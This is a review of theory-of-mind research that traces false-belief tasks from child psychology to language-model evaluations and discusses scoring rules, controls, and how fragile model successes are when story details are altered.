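# Theory-of-mind tests for language models: belief attribution, fragile results and the weight of rare failures

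## Theory of mind and the false-belief test

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and desires to others and use them to predict behaviour. Developmental psychologists have studied it in children since the early 1980s, mostly with short stories in which a character believes something untrue and the child has to say what that character will do. Since 2022 researchers have also given written versions of these stories to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models often answer the standard stories correctly but go wrong when someone changes a detail that should make the answer easier. Researchers disagree about how much these failures count against the successes, which depends partly on what the stories measure.

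### Origin of the term

The phrase "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), two psychologists who worked with chimpanzees. They wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if he "imputes mental states to himself ...". They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because someone who infers them can use them to predict what another creature will do. They deliberately considered only whether a chimpanzee made such inferences at all, leaving aside whether the inferences were accurate or covered every state that humans infer.

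Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched thirty-second videotapes of a human actor who could not reach some bananas, then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff thought she saw the actor as wanting the bananas and knowing how to get them, but they considered three other explanations. Sarah might have matched objects in the photograph to objects on the screen, which they ruled out by putting every object in every scene. She might have completed a sequence familiar from her own life, without thinking about anyone's mind. Or she might have put herself in the actor's place and picked what she would do there. They acknowledged that this first experiment could not distinguish the last two explanations from a theory of mind.

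Several commentators on the paper, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, suggested a sharper test. Bloom and German (2000) restate the argument in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. Suppose there is chocolate in a basket and a hungry person comes in looking for food. An observer who predicts that the person will look in the basket may be attributing a belief to them, or may be relying only on where the chocolate is. As long as the belief is true, both methods give the same prediction, so even many correct predictions can't show which one the observer is using. The predictions differ when the belief is false. If the person thinks the chocolate is in the basket but it is really in a box, they will look in the basket, while an observer who considers only the chocolate's actual location will predict the box.

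### The two classic tasks

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built a task for young children on this idea in 1983. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) retell the task's story in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The child is asked where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. Stories in which an object moves while a character is absent are called unexpected-transfer tasks.

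The best-known version of the test, from *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985), uses two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket. As controls, the experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning. A child who gets either of these wrong may have lost track of the story, in which case the answer about Sally is not evidence of how well the child understands belief.

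The experimenters ran the story twice, the second time with the experimenter's pocket as a new hiding place. All 61 children answered the control questions correctly both times. On the question about Sally, 23 of the 27 typically developing children, whose average age was four years and five months, passed both trials, as did 12 of the 14 children with Down's syndrome. Only 4 of the 20 autistic children did. The other 16 pointed to where the marble really was, which in the second trial was the pocket. The experimenters could therefore rule out a habit of pointing at the box, which would have looked the same as reporting the marble's true location if there had been only two hiding places.

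The unexpected-contents task uses a misleading container instead of an absent character. An experimenter shows a child a tube of Smarties, a brand of chocolate sweets, and the child says there are sweets inside. The experimenter then opens the tube to show that it holds a pencil, and asks what someone who has not looked inside will think is in it. A child who understands false belief says sweets, while younger children tend to say a pencil. The experimenter can also ask what the child thought was in the tube before it was opened. Younger children tend to get this wrong too, although they said the answer aloud a moment earlier.

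In *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief*, Perner, Leekam and Wimmer (1987) argue that young children have this difficulty because they lack a concept. They also consider three less interesting explanations: that children forget the essential facts, do not understand the ordinary expectations that produce a false belief, or misread the question. Michal Kosinski later wrote new transfer and contents stories to test language models.

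### The age at which children pass

By the late 1990s the findings had become hard to reconcile. Some psychologists reported that three-year-olds could pass if the experimenter simplified the task, and others doubted that there was much of an age trend at all. Wellman and colleagues therefore pooled 178 studies. Their age curve rests on 362 experimental conditions that asked about another person's belief and met stricter standards, among them that more than 80% of the children passed the control questions. If *p* is the proportion of correct answers, the line that best fits those conditions is

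ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −3.96 + 0.09 × age in months.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. At 44 months the right side is zero, so a child is as likely to be right as wrong. Each further year multiplies the odds by about 2.9, so roughly 75% of answers are correct at 56 months. Children of 41 months and younger scored below chance, and children of 48 months and older scored above it.

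The below-chance scores matter as much as the passes. Nearly all the tasks offered two possible answers, so a child who guessed would be right half the time. The youngest children in the analysis, at 30 months, were wrong more than 80% of the time. Their errors were systematic. When asked what someone believed, they tended to answer with what was actually true.

Wellman and colleagues also checked which details of the test affected children's scores. Scores did not depend on whether the story was about a moved object or a misleading container, whether the character was a puppet or a real person, or whether the experimenter asked where the character would look, what he would think or what he would say. Some changes did raise scores, such as presenting the switch as a deliberate trick, which would take a child from 50% to 66% correct. But these changes helped children of all ages by a similar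 amount, and even with the most favourable combination of three helpful features, predicted scores were reliably above chance only from 40 months. Wellman and colleagues took the indifference to irrelevant details as a sign that the children's answers came from a general conception of belief, not from features of particular materials. Researchers who alter the stories they give to language models are looking for the same kind of stability.

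Wellman and colleagues found no reliable difference in how well children answered questions about their own earlier beliefs and about someone else's. But Sobel (2023), in *Growing out of your own mind*, reanalysed the contents task using 91 papers and datasets and found that three-year-olds did better on their own earlier beliefs, while older children did better on other people's. Performance still generally improved with age.

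Psychologists have also disputed what a failure means. Bloom and German point out that to pass the Sally-Anne task, a child must follow two characters, realise that Sally could not have seen the switch, remember both locations, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. Three-year-olds also fail a "false photograph" task, in which someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child must say what the picture shows. That task involves no false belief, so children may fail both tasks partly because they struggle to set aside the present state of the world. Bloom and German concluded that failing the test is weak evidence about a child's concepts, whereas a pass by a two-year-old or a chimpanzee would be an important finding.

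### Beliefs about beliefs

People also have beliefs about other people's beliefs, and psychologists classify belief attributions by how many layers they have. Suppose Sally peeps through the keyhole and sees Anne move the marble, but Anne does not notice her. "Sally thinks the marble is in the box" is a first-order attribution, and in this case Sally's belief is true. "Anne thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" is second-order, and Anne is wrong about what Sally thinks. Anne therefore expects Sally to look in the basket, even though Sally will look in the box.

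Each additional "thinks that" adds an order of belief attribution. Premack and Woodruff remarked that about four such steps are enough to make humans uncomfortable. Higher-order questions are useful for testing adults and language models because the original Sally-Anne story may be too easy to reveal differences in their ability.

### What makes a test valid

Many theory-of-mind tests may not measure theory of mind. In *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, Quesque and Rossetti (2020) reviewed the classic tests and argued that most do not require anyone to represent another person's mental state. They proposed two conditions for a valid task, which de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) summarise for use with language models in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. The first, "non-merging", requires the attributed mental state to differ from the test-taker's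 own, because otherwise the test-taker could pass by reporting its own view. The second, "mentalizing", is that no process simpler than theory of mind should be able to explain success.

*The theory of mind construct in adulthood* follows an analysis in which false-belief tasks meet both conditions but the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test does not. In that test, people choose a word for what a pair of photographed eyes expresses. It does not meet both conditions because people can do this by recognising and sorting facial cues.

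A false-belief story satisfies non-merging by design, since the reader knows where the marble is and Sally does not. Whether it satisfies the second condition depends on who is taking the test, because a test-taker can use shortcuts that give correct answers on familiar items without tracking what anyone believes. "Name the place where the object was first" works for the Sally-Anne story, and "repeat what the label says" works for the Smarties tube. A four-year-old has had little opportunity to learn these rules from other examples of the test, but this is much less safe to assume of a system that has processed a large share of the world's published text.

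Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, make the point with a different test. Psychologists put a red dot on the forehead of an animal or a child in front of a mirror, and count reaching for one's own forehead as a sign of self-recognition. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this would show neither that it recognises itself nor that the test is worthless for children.

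### Language models as test-takers

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a piece of text, called the prompt, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a longer answer, it picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers usually train chatbots further to answer questions and follow instructions, but they still produce answers one token at a time.

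This gives an experimenter two ways to ask the Sally-Anne question. One is to end the story with the unfinished sentence "Sally will look for the marble in the" and compare the probabilities the model assigns to "basket" and "box". The other is to let the model write an answer and grade it. The probabilities carry more information because they distinguish a model that puts 95% on "basket" from one that puts 55% on it, even though both would usually write "basket".

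A setting called the sampling temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of tokens. Usually, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. In a made-up case, the correct answer, "basket", has a probability of 0.8 and "box" has 0.2. At a temperature of 1 these probabilities are unchanged, and about one answer in five will be wrong. At 0.5 the probability of "basket" rises to about 0.94, and at 2 it falls to about 0.67. At zero the model always takes the most likely token. De Haan and colleagues note that researchers commonly choose zero so that others can repeat their results, but many reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do not let the user set the temperature, so a single answer may be right or wrong by chance.

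The test may also have been in a model's training data. The Sally-Anne story appears in decades of papers and textbooks, and some of the altered versions that researchers wrote to expose models' errors are now public too. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories for that reason. Experimenters who test children worry mainly that a child who fails may still have the ability, but with a language model they have as much reason to doubt a success as a failure.

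How do language models respond to these stories, both in the standard form and with the details changed? And what can we conclude from their answers about whether they have theory of mind, given that researchers do not fully agree on what having it would mean?

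## How the test is given to a language model and scored

### Attempts before 2023

Computer scientists gave versions of the Sally-Anne test to neural networks years before ChatGPT. For *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018), Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues wrote a program that builds stories from a small set of simple sentences: Anne enters the kitchen, Sally enters the kitchen, the milk is in the fridge, Sally leaves, Anne moves the milk to the pantry. Sally sees the move in some stories and misses it in others. In a third kind, which tests second-order attribution, Sally comes back after Anne has left and sees where the milk is now. Each story ends with one of the three Sally-Anne questions or a second-order question about where Anne thinks Sally will look.

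The experimenters trained four networks on thousands of these stories and counted a network as successful only if it answered more than 95% of all questions correctly. All four got every question right when a text contained a single story. When several stories ran together in one text, average scores fell to between 82% and 94%, so no network passed. One network had a separate memory for each character, which should have made it easier to keep their beliefs apart. It averaged 91%, but it answered only 56% of the most important questions, those about where Sally would look in false-belief stories, which is little better than guessing between two places. When the experimenters inserted irrelevant sentences at random, the averages dropped by another 4 to 17 points.

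Those networks had learned from the test stories. A large language model learns from general text, and Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, asked whether that was enough to answer such questions. They used ToMi, a later set of computer-generated Sally-Anne stories, to test GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. They put up to 24 solved examples in the prompt and took as the model's answer whichever of the two locations it gave the higher probability. GPT-3 answered 90–100% of the factual questions correctly but at most 60% of the questions about beliefs, where guessing would give 50%. With a few examples in the prompt, it tended to name the object's latest location, which is right only when the character saw the move.

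Larger versions of GPT-3 did only slightly better than the smaller ones, which reached about 55%. Sap and colleagues concluded that increasing size alone was probably not the best way to give models social understanding. Newer models soon did far better on stories of this kind.

### Kosinski's forty tasks

In February 2023, Michal Kosinski of Stanford University posted *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, the first version of the paper that set off the current dispute. He argued that the ability to solve false-belief tasks may have appeared as a by-product of training on human language, which is full of descriptions of people with mistaken beliefs. He changed the test considerably before the paper was published in a journal as *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), and the final design is stronger.

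The test has 40 tasks, half unexpected-contents and half unexpected-transfer. Research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote new stories for all the tasks, because the published ones could have been in the models' training data. In one unexpected-contents task, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn with the label "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and reads the label without looking inside.

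The model then has to complete two sentences, which it receives separately. One is about what the bag contains. Sam opens it and "can clearly see that it is full of", and the right answer is popcorn. The other is about what Sam believes. She has not looked inside when she calls a friend to say that she has just found a bag full of something, and the right answer is chocolate.

The belief prompt avoids words such as "thinks" and "believes" because Kosinski worried that mentioning a belief at all hints that it is false. In the first version of the study, he compared two wordings on davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 from November 2022. After "She believes that the bag is full of", the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. After a less direct prompt, in which Sam is delighted with her find because she loves eating something, it gave 82%. The answer was the same, but part of the model's confidence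 seems to have come from the wording.

Each false-belief story has three true-belief controls, minimally changed versions in which the character knows the truth. In the controls for the bag story, Sam looks inside, or someone tells her what the bag contains, or the label is accurate. In one transfer task, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. In the controls, John watches Mark move the cat before they both go out, or Mark phones John to tell him it has been moved, or Mark takes the cat out, plays with it and puts it back in the basket.

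Finally, all four stories appear again in reverse, with chocolate in the bag and "popcorn" on the label, or with the cat starting in the box. A model biased toward the word "chocolate" will fail one of the two versions. Each task therefore has eight stories and 16 prompts, and Kosinski counted it as solved only if the model completed all 16 correctly.

A program did most of the grading by comparing the first word of the model's answer with the expected word. Kosinski's team read the irregular answers and accepted about 1% of them, for example when a model wrote "bullets" instead of "ammunition". Some of the answers they rejected were vague but not clearly wrong, such as one saying that a detective believes a container holds "valuable evidence". The models' true scores may therefore be a little higher than the published ones.

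### Following a story sentence by sentence

To see how the answers changed as a story went on, Kosinski also showed GPT-4 the popcorn story one sentence at a time and gave it both prompts after every sentence. For the examples he discusses in detail, he sampled 1,000 completions to estimate the probability of each answer.

For the prompt about the facts, the probability of "popcorn" rose to 100% after the first sentence and stayed there, even after the story mentioned the misleading label. The model also completed the belief prompt with "popcorn" after the first sentence, which is reasonable, since nothing yet suggests that Sam is mistaken. For the belief prompt, the probability of "chocolate" began to rise when the story mentioned the label and reached 100% only after the sentence in which Sam does not look inside. The reversed story produced the same pattern with "popcorn" and "chocolate"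 swapped.

In an earlier run with davinci-003, Kosinski added a sentence in which Sam opens the bag, and the probability of "chocolate" fell back to about 0%. In the cat story, he added an episode in which Mark moves the cat while John is watching. The probability that John would look in the basket dropped from 80% to 10%. It rose again when John put the cat back, and stayed high when Mark moved the cat again while John was away. A rule such as "people look where they last put things" does not predict the drop to 10%.

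He also shuffled the words of each example story into 10,000 random orders to check whether the presence of certain words was enough to solve the task. Davinci-003 solved only 11% of the shuffled cat stories.

These curves are good evidence that the model wasn't relying on the crudest shortcuts, because its answers depended on what the character had seen. But they come from one contents story and one transfer story, so they illustrate what a model can do but don't measure how often it does it.

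### Results

Kosinski gave the final test to eleven models. The small and older ones solved none of the tasks, and a version of GPT-3 from January 2022 solved 5%. Davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT in early 2023, each solved 20%. The June 2023 release of GPT-4 solved 75%, getting 18 of the 20 contents tasks and 12 of the 20 transfer tasks right.

With only 40 tasks, the scores are imprecise. Kosinski gives a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 84% for GPT-4, but the usual formula gives about 62% to 88% for 40 tasks. It gives his narrower range for 80 tasks. The gap between GPT-4 and the older models is still far too large to be chance, but the wider interval makes the difference between the contents and transfer tasks less certain.

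He also found a correlation of 0.98 between models' scores on the two types of task, and took this as a sign that a single ability, such as detecting false beliefs, underlies both. The correlation is weak support for that, because most of the eleven models scored at or near zero on both types and GPT-4 scored high on both. Almost any two language tests on which larger and newer models score higher would show a similar correlation.

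The scores in the first version of the paper were much higher. In March 2023 Kosinski reported 90% for davinci-003 and 95% for GPT-4. That version had no true-belief controls, and each task consisted of one false-belief story and its reversal, with three prompts for each. He later revised the stories on the advice of the journal's reviewers, and davinci-003's score fell from 90% to 60%. When he added the controls, it fell to 20%.

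GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%, and Kosinski takes this as evidence that its answers are robust. But both the model release and the test version changed between the two scores, so the drop can't be attributed to the controls alone. The whole drop came from the transfer tasks, where GPT-4's score fell from 100% to 60%, while it solved 90% of the contents tasks both times.

Hu and colleagues place the study in a group of papers from 2023 and 2024 that reported human-level results for GPT-4 on tests of hints and misdirection as well as false beliefs. Success on the standard stories is no longer limited to the largest models. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) start from this success and investigate how models achieve it, mainly in a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training),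 far fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion.

### What all-or-nothing scoring does

Kosinski's rule is all-or-nothing, so one wrong answer in 16 means no credit. This gives very different results from an average score, and the following examples use invented models to show why.

The first model always states the real contents of the bag correctly, but when a prompt concerns Sam's belief, it repeats the label.

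| Version of the story | Contents | Label | Sam's belief | Model's answer about her belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam reads the label without looking inside | popcorn | chocolate | chocolate | chocolate (right) |
| Sam looks inside | popcorn | chocolate | popcorn | chocolate (wrong) |
| Someone tells Sam what is inside | popcorn | chocolate | popcorn | chocolate (wrong) |
| The label is accurate | popcorn | popcorn | popcorn | popcorn (right) |

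The reversed stories double these numbers. The model gets all eight factual prompts and four of the eight belief prompts right, so its average score is 12 out of 16, or 75%, even though it solves no tasks.

A model that gives the real contents as Sam's belief makes the error three-year-olds tend to make. It is wrong only about the false-belief story and its reversal, so it gets 14 of the 16 prompts right, or 87.5%. Its average is higher than the first model's, even though it never attributes a false belief to anyone and, like the first model, solves no tasks.

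The 2023 version of the test had no controls, so the model that repeats labels would have answered every prompt in every contents task correctly, in both directions. A model following the matching rule for the transfer tasks, "name the place where the object was first", would have done equally well on those. So davinci-003 could have scored its 90% in March 2023 either by attributing beliefs or by following rules of this kind. Around the same time, Tomer Ullman published versions of two of the stories, altered so that the character knew the truth, and davinci-003 failed them.

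All-or-nothing scoring is also hard on a model that follows no bad rule and just makes occasional mistakes. If *p* is the probability of a correct answer to each prompt, and errors are independent of one another, then

probability of solving a task = *p*¹⁶.

A model that answers 98% of prompts correctly will solve about 72% of tasks, and one that answers 90% correctly will solve about 19%. Random guessing between two answers would solve one task in 65,536. GPT-4's task score of 75% would correspond to about 98% accuracy per prompt, and davinci-003's 20% to about 90%. On this assumption, the 55-point gap between the models comes from a difference of roughly eight points in accuracy per prompt. Some of the apparent improvement from one generation of models to the next may therefore be an effect of the scoring.

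Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and how they are distributed can greatly change the share of tasks solved. Three models could each have an average score of 75%. If the first gets every prompt wrong in a quarter of the tasks and every prompt right in the rest, it solves 75% of the tasks. The second makes its errors at random and solves about 1%, while the third repeats labels and solves none. Telling them apart requires knowing which prompts each model got wrong, which neither the average score nor the share of tasks solved shows.

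The same arithmetic could account for the fall in davinci-003's score. Adding the controls raised the number of prompts per task from four to 16. A model with purely random errors that solved 60% of the four-prompt tasks would solve 0.6⁴, or about 13%, of the 16-prompt ones. Davinci-003 solved 20%, so the drop is about as large as one would expect from the longer test alone. This drop alone doesn't show that the model had been using a shortcut that the controls exposed. Only a breakdown of errors by type of story could show whether the controls were especially hard for it.

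GPT-4's result is easier to interpret. It solved 30 of 40 tasks, with all 16 prompts correct in each, which it could not have done by repeating labels, reporting reality or assuming that characters are always wrong. It could still have used subtler rules. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter in the journal that published Kosinski's paper, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) welcome the controls but argue that simpler explanations remain. The new stories have new characters and objects, but they follow the same pattern as the old ones, which a model could have learned from its training data. They would prefer tasks with a radically different structure. They also think it likely that developers trained newer models on theory-of-mind tasks, but their only evidence is the sudden rise in scores.

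In reply to the general worry about memorisation, Kosinski argues that a model which had memorised similar stories would still need something like theory of mind to adapt the remembered answers to the controls and reversals. He adds that exposure to stories about mistaken people is part of his explanation, since children seem to learn about beliefs this way too. This point is fair for stories in general but less convincing for close copies of the test, because a model that has seen many false-belief stories together with their controls could learn which wording goes with which answer.

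### The comparison with six-year-olds

*Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* equates GPT-4's 75% with the performance of six-year-old children in earlier studies. This comparison, now the best-known part of the result, is weak because the children were scored differently. Kosinski did not give his tasks to children. He took their scores from the meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues, who measured the proportion of false-belief questions that children answered correctly. A child who got one of two questions right contributed 50% but would have scored zero under Kosinski's rule.

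The age is also questionable. On the age curve of Wellman and colleagues, children score 75% at four years and eight months, and six-year-olds would score about 93%. Ignoring the difference in scoring, GPT-4's 75% would match the score of a child of about four and a half.

But the difference in scoring favours the children, because they had to pass only factual controls, not true-belief ones. *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025) describes a pattern that several laboratories have found. Children under four tend to pass true-belief tasks and fail false-belief ones. From about four, they tend to pass false-belief tasks and fail true-belief ones, and they reliably pass both only at around eight to ten.

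Schidelko and Rakoczy tested 165 children aged four to seven and concentrated on the 117 who had passed a standard false-belief task. In the most ordinary true-belief version, a cat watches someone move its flower from one box to another, goes away and comes back. The experimenter asks where the cat will look first. About 20% of the answers were correct, and the rest named the box where the flower had been at the start. The plot is almost the same as in Kosinski's control, in which John sees Mark move the cat, goes out and comes home. If six-year-olds did as badly on that control, most of them would fail the whole task, and GPT-4's 75% would be well above their score.

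Some psychologists conclude from this pattern that children of four to six do not yet understand belief and instead rely on a shortcut, assuming that someone who cannot see the object does not know where it is and will look in the wrong place. Schidelko and Rakoczy think the children are confused by a question whose answer is too obvious. To test this, they added a cow that had not seen the object being moved, so that it made sense to ask what each animal would do. The children then did well on both questions, even though the cat still went away and came back, which should have produced wrong answers if they were using the shortcut. Children, at least, can therefore understand belief and still score low on a true-belief control.

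Kosinski's prompts might confuse children less than questions from an adult who already knows the answer, because they are sentences to complete. He also points out that children in these studies had puppets and pictures to help them, while the models had only text, although language models are trained on text. Matching GPT-4's performance to a child's age would require children to complete the same 16 prompts under the same scoring rule.

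## Small changes to the story that reverse the answer

The first version of Kosinski's test had no stories in which the character knew the truth. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) supplied some within weeks. Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard University, rewrote the stories of Sam's popcorn and John's cat in four ways each. In every new version, the character either has a way of knowing the truth or no longer has a reason to be wrong. Someone who understands why Sam was mistaken in the original story should find the new ones easy.

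Ullman gave the stories to davinci-003 (he calls it GPT-3.5), the model with the best results in Kosinski's study at the time. He kept Kosinski's sentence-completion method.

### The eight altered stories

In the first new version of the popcorn story, the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn despite the label. In the second, Sam looks at the label but cannot read. In the third, a friend has already told her that the bag contains popcorn and that she should ignore the label, and the story states that Sam believes her friend. In the fourth, Sam fills the bag with popcorn herself, writes "chocolate" on a label, sticks it on the bag and then reads it.

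The changes to the cat story are similar. In one version, a glass chest replaces the basket and the box is transparent plastic, so John should see the cat when he comes home. In another, Mark moves the cat from the top of the basket to the top of the box, and John looks around the room when he returns. In the third, Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat to the box, and John believes him. The fourth version keeps the original events, except that both men come back together and the question is about Mark, who put the cat in the box himself.

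Each story had two of Kosinski's belief prompts: one with the word "believes" or "thinks", and a less direct one about what Sam loves eating or where John will look for the cat. The table gives the probability of the wrong answer, which is "chocolate" for the popcorn stories and the cat's first location for the others.

| Altered story | Answer the story supports | Wrong answer, "believes" or "thinks" | Wrong answer, less direct prompt |
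|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | anything but chocolate | 98% | 78% |
| A trusted friend has warned Sam | popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled and labelled the bag | popcorn | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | box | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | box | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John about the move | box | 97% | 94% |
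| The question is about Mark | box | 99% | 54% |

Davinci-003 preferred the wrong answer in 15 of the 16 cases. On the less direct prompt, it gave "chocolate" a probability of 82% in the original popcorn story, where that answer was right. Ullman added facts that should have settled the question, but the probability fell only to 78% when Sam could not read and to 81% with the friend's warning.

The errors fit a model that repeats the label or names the object's original location. The question about Mark tests the second shortcut most directly because it requires no knowledge of plastic or phone calls. Ullman reasoned that a model that had learned from many Sally-Anne stories that people look where the object isn't would give the same answer for both men. The model did so on the "thinks" prompt. On the search prompt it split almost evenly, with 54% for the basket and 43% for the box, so a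 fixed rule does not explain all of its answers.

Ullman briefly describes other versions he tried. The model still failed the transparent-container story when John looked carefully around the room, and it failed when the containers were opaque but the cat's tail was sticking out of the box. It made similar mistakes when John phoned Mark and asked him to move the cat. In the popcorn stories, the label had a particularly strong effect when Sam read it at the end.

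Some of the eight stories are better tests than others. If Sam cannot read, she has no idea what is in the bag, yet the prompt "She believes that the bag is full of" requires the model to name something. Ullman claims only that it shouldn't name chocolate. All four cat stories also keep a version of Kosinski's closing sentence, that John "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away". In the phone-call story, this comes close to contradicting the call. A careful reader would probably still choose the box, but the sentence hints at the wrong answer. The stories about the friend's warning and Sam's own label have neither problem, and the model failed those too.

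### A stray double space

An earlier version of Ullman's paper reported that davinci-003 also failed the less direct prompt about the transparent bag. He later corrected this. His original prompt had contained two spaces instead of one before the words "Sam finds the bag". With a single space, the model gave popcorn 58% and chocolate 36%, which is the right way round. With the double space, it gave chocolate 53% and popcorn 39%. (The correction prints both of the last two figures as chocolate, but the second must be popcorn.)

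No human reader would treat the extra space as information about Sam. But an experimenter who ran only one of these prompts and recorded only the more likely word would have concluded that the model did or didn't understand transparent bags depending on a typing error. This makes successes as unreliable as failures, since a model that answers one story correctly might get it wrong after an equally meaningless change.

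The extra space reduced the odds of popcorn against chocolate by a factor of 2.2, from about 1.6:1 to about 0.7:1. A shift of the same size towards the correct answer would fix two of the model's 15 wrong answers, those to the less direct prompt about the bag that Sam labelled herself and to the prompt about where Mark will look. The other 13 would still be wrong, most of them by a wide margin. The correction therefore weakens the case for only a few of Ullman's failures, although other small changes could have larger effects.

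The wording of the prompt mattered even more than the spacing. For the transparent bag, the model gave chocolate a 95% probability after "She believes that the bag is full of" but only 36% after the sentence about what Sam loves eating. These figures are consistent with Kosinski's worry about the word "believes". They also make it hard to say what the model "attributed" to Sam, since two reasonable prompts about her at the same moment in the story produced opposite answers.

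Ullman says he did not describe every case he tried, and he does not report how many alterations the model handled correctly. His stories show that failures exist and were not hard to find, but not how common they are. He argued that a few such failures should outweigh a high average. Estimating how often a model fails requires applying the same alteration to many stories, and Ullman chose not to publish a program for generating them because he expected future models to learn from its output. Other researchers wrote larger sets by hand.

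### The same alterations on more stories

A few months after Ullman's paper, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) tested 15 models, including GPT-4, to find out whether the models had a general ability or were picking up hints from the wording of the tests. The title of their paper, *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but relied on subtle hints from his owner.

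Results varied greatly across the six sets of questions. The best model scored 96% on the oldest set, which asks about the feelings and motives of triangles and circles moving around a box. GPT-4 scored 27% on stories in which someone makes a tactless remark without realising it, less than it would have got by always giving the most common answer. The method of asking also affected scores. On questions about everyday social situations, GPT-4 scored 79% when it chose an option directly and 72% when it reasoned step by step first.

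One of the six sets applied Ullman's alterations to all of Kosinski's original stories, with up to four new versions of each. One researcher wrote each story and another checked it. The set has 110 contents stories and 73 transfer stories, with about 13 transfer stories per alteration. The experimenters tested several GPT models on multiple-choice questions at a temperature of zero and averaged the scores on the two belief questions.

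The March 2023 release of GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly on the original transfer stories. It scored 83.3% when someone told the character about the move, and 68.8% on questions about the other person. It scored 0% when the object was on the containers instead of in them, or when the containers were transparent. Guessing would have produced some correct answers, so GPT-4 was making a consistent error, as three-year-olds do on false-belief tasks.

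Davinci-002, an older model, did much better on the same alterations. It scored 71.4% with "on", 66.7% with transparent containers and 93.8% on the questions about the other person. These scores may simply reflect a tendency to report where the object actually is, rather than an ability that later models lost. The object's actual location is the right answer in all of Ullman's transfer alterations, so a model that ignores beliefs and always reports reality would score 100% on them and 0% on the original false-belief stories. Davinci-002 did worse than GPT-4 on the originals, as one would expect if it leaned towards reporting reality. Its higher scores on the alterations are therefore not good evidence that it understood transparency better. Interpreting a model's score on the altered stories also requires its score on the originals.

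Shapira and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than earlier models on contents stories in which the character could not read the label or had written it. Both did reasonably well on control stories in which the label was accurate, but a model can pass those by repeating the label.

In one example from their paper, a small change to the story led ChatGPT to make a mistake. Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B. In the false-belief version, Natalie leaves the room before the move and comes back afterwards. In the control, she never leaves. ChatGPT answered that Natalie would look in box A both times. For the control, it explained that she had not seen Michal move the ring, which would have been correct for the familiar false-belief version but has no basis in the control story.

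Shapira and colleagues also compared results on Kosinski's stories with results on the computer-generated ToMi stories, which they rewrote as sentences to complete so that the format matched Kosinski's. GPT-4 scored 87% on Kosinski's stories and 52% on the ToMi ones, excluding second-order questions. The researchers suspect that the models recognised a pattern in Kosinski's stories, which closely resemble one another. But the ToMi stories are also more mechanically worded and sometimes omit or repeat events, so the gap may have other causes.

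### Ten kinds of alteration

Nickel, Schrewe and Flek (2024), of the University of Bonn, wrote seven new base stories for *Probing the Robustness of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, four about contents and three about transfers, and altered each in up to ten ways. They took five kinds of alteration from Ullman and added five of their own. Including the unaltered versions, this made 68 stories. They expanded each story into 16 questions, following Kosinski's system of controls and reversals, for a total of 1,088 questions.

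The four open models tested (models whose parameters anyone can download) answered between 58% and 74% of the questions correctly. Under Kosinski's all-or-nothing rule, they solved between 0% and 4.4% of the stories. Three of the four solved no unaltered stories, so this scoring could not show which alterations were hardest. The average scores were more useful for comparing alterations, and all four models scored lowest on stories in which something changes by itself, such as green mangoes that ripen and turn red inside a box.

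Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, used the same design with six open models, the newest of which were Llama 3 70B and DBRX from 2024. They asked every question twice, once for a direct answer and once with step-by-step prompting, where the model had to state the character's belief after each sentence of the story before answering. The table shows the six models' average accuracy on the false-belief questions for the original stories.

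| Alteration | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 90% |
| The question is about another character | 72% | 77% |
| The story contains irrelevant details | 67% | 79% |
| The object changes by itself | 56% | 44% |
| The character relies on past experience, such as a bag that has always held sweets | 51% | 52% |
| The character filled or labelled the container | 46% | 50% |
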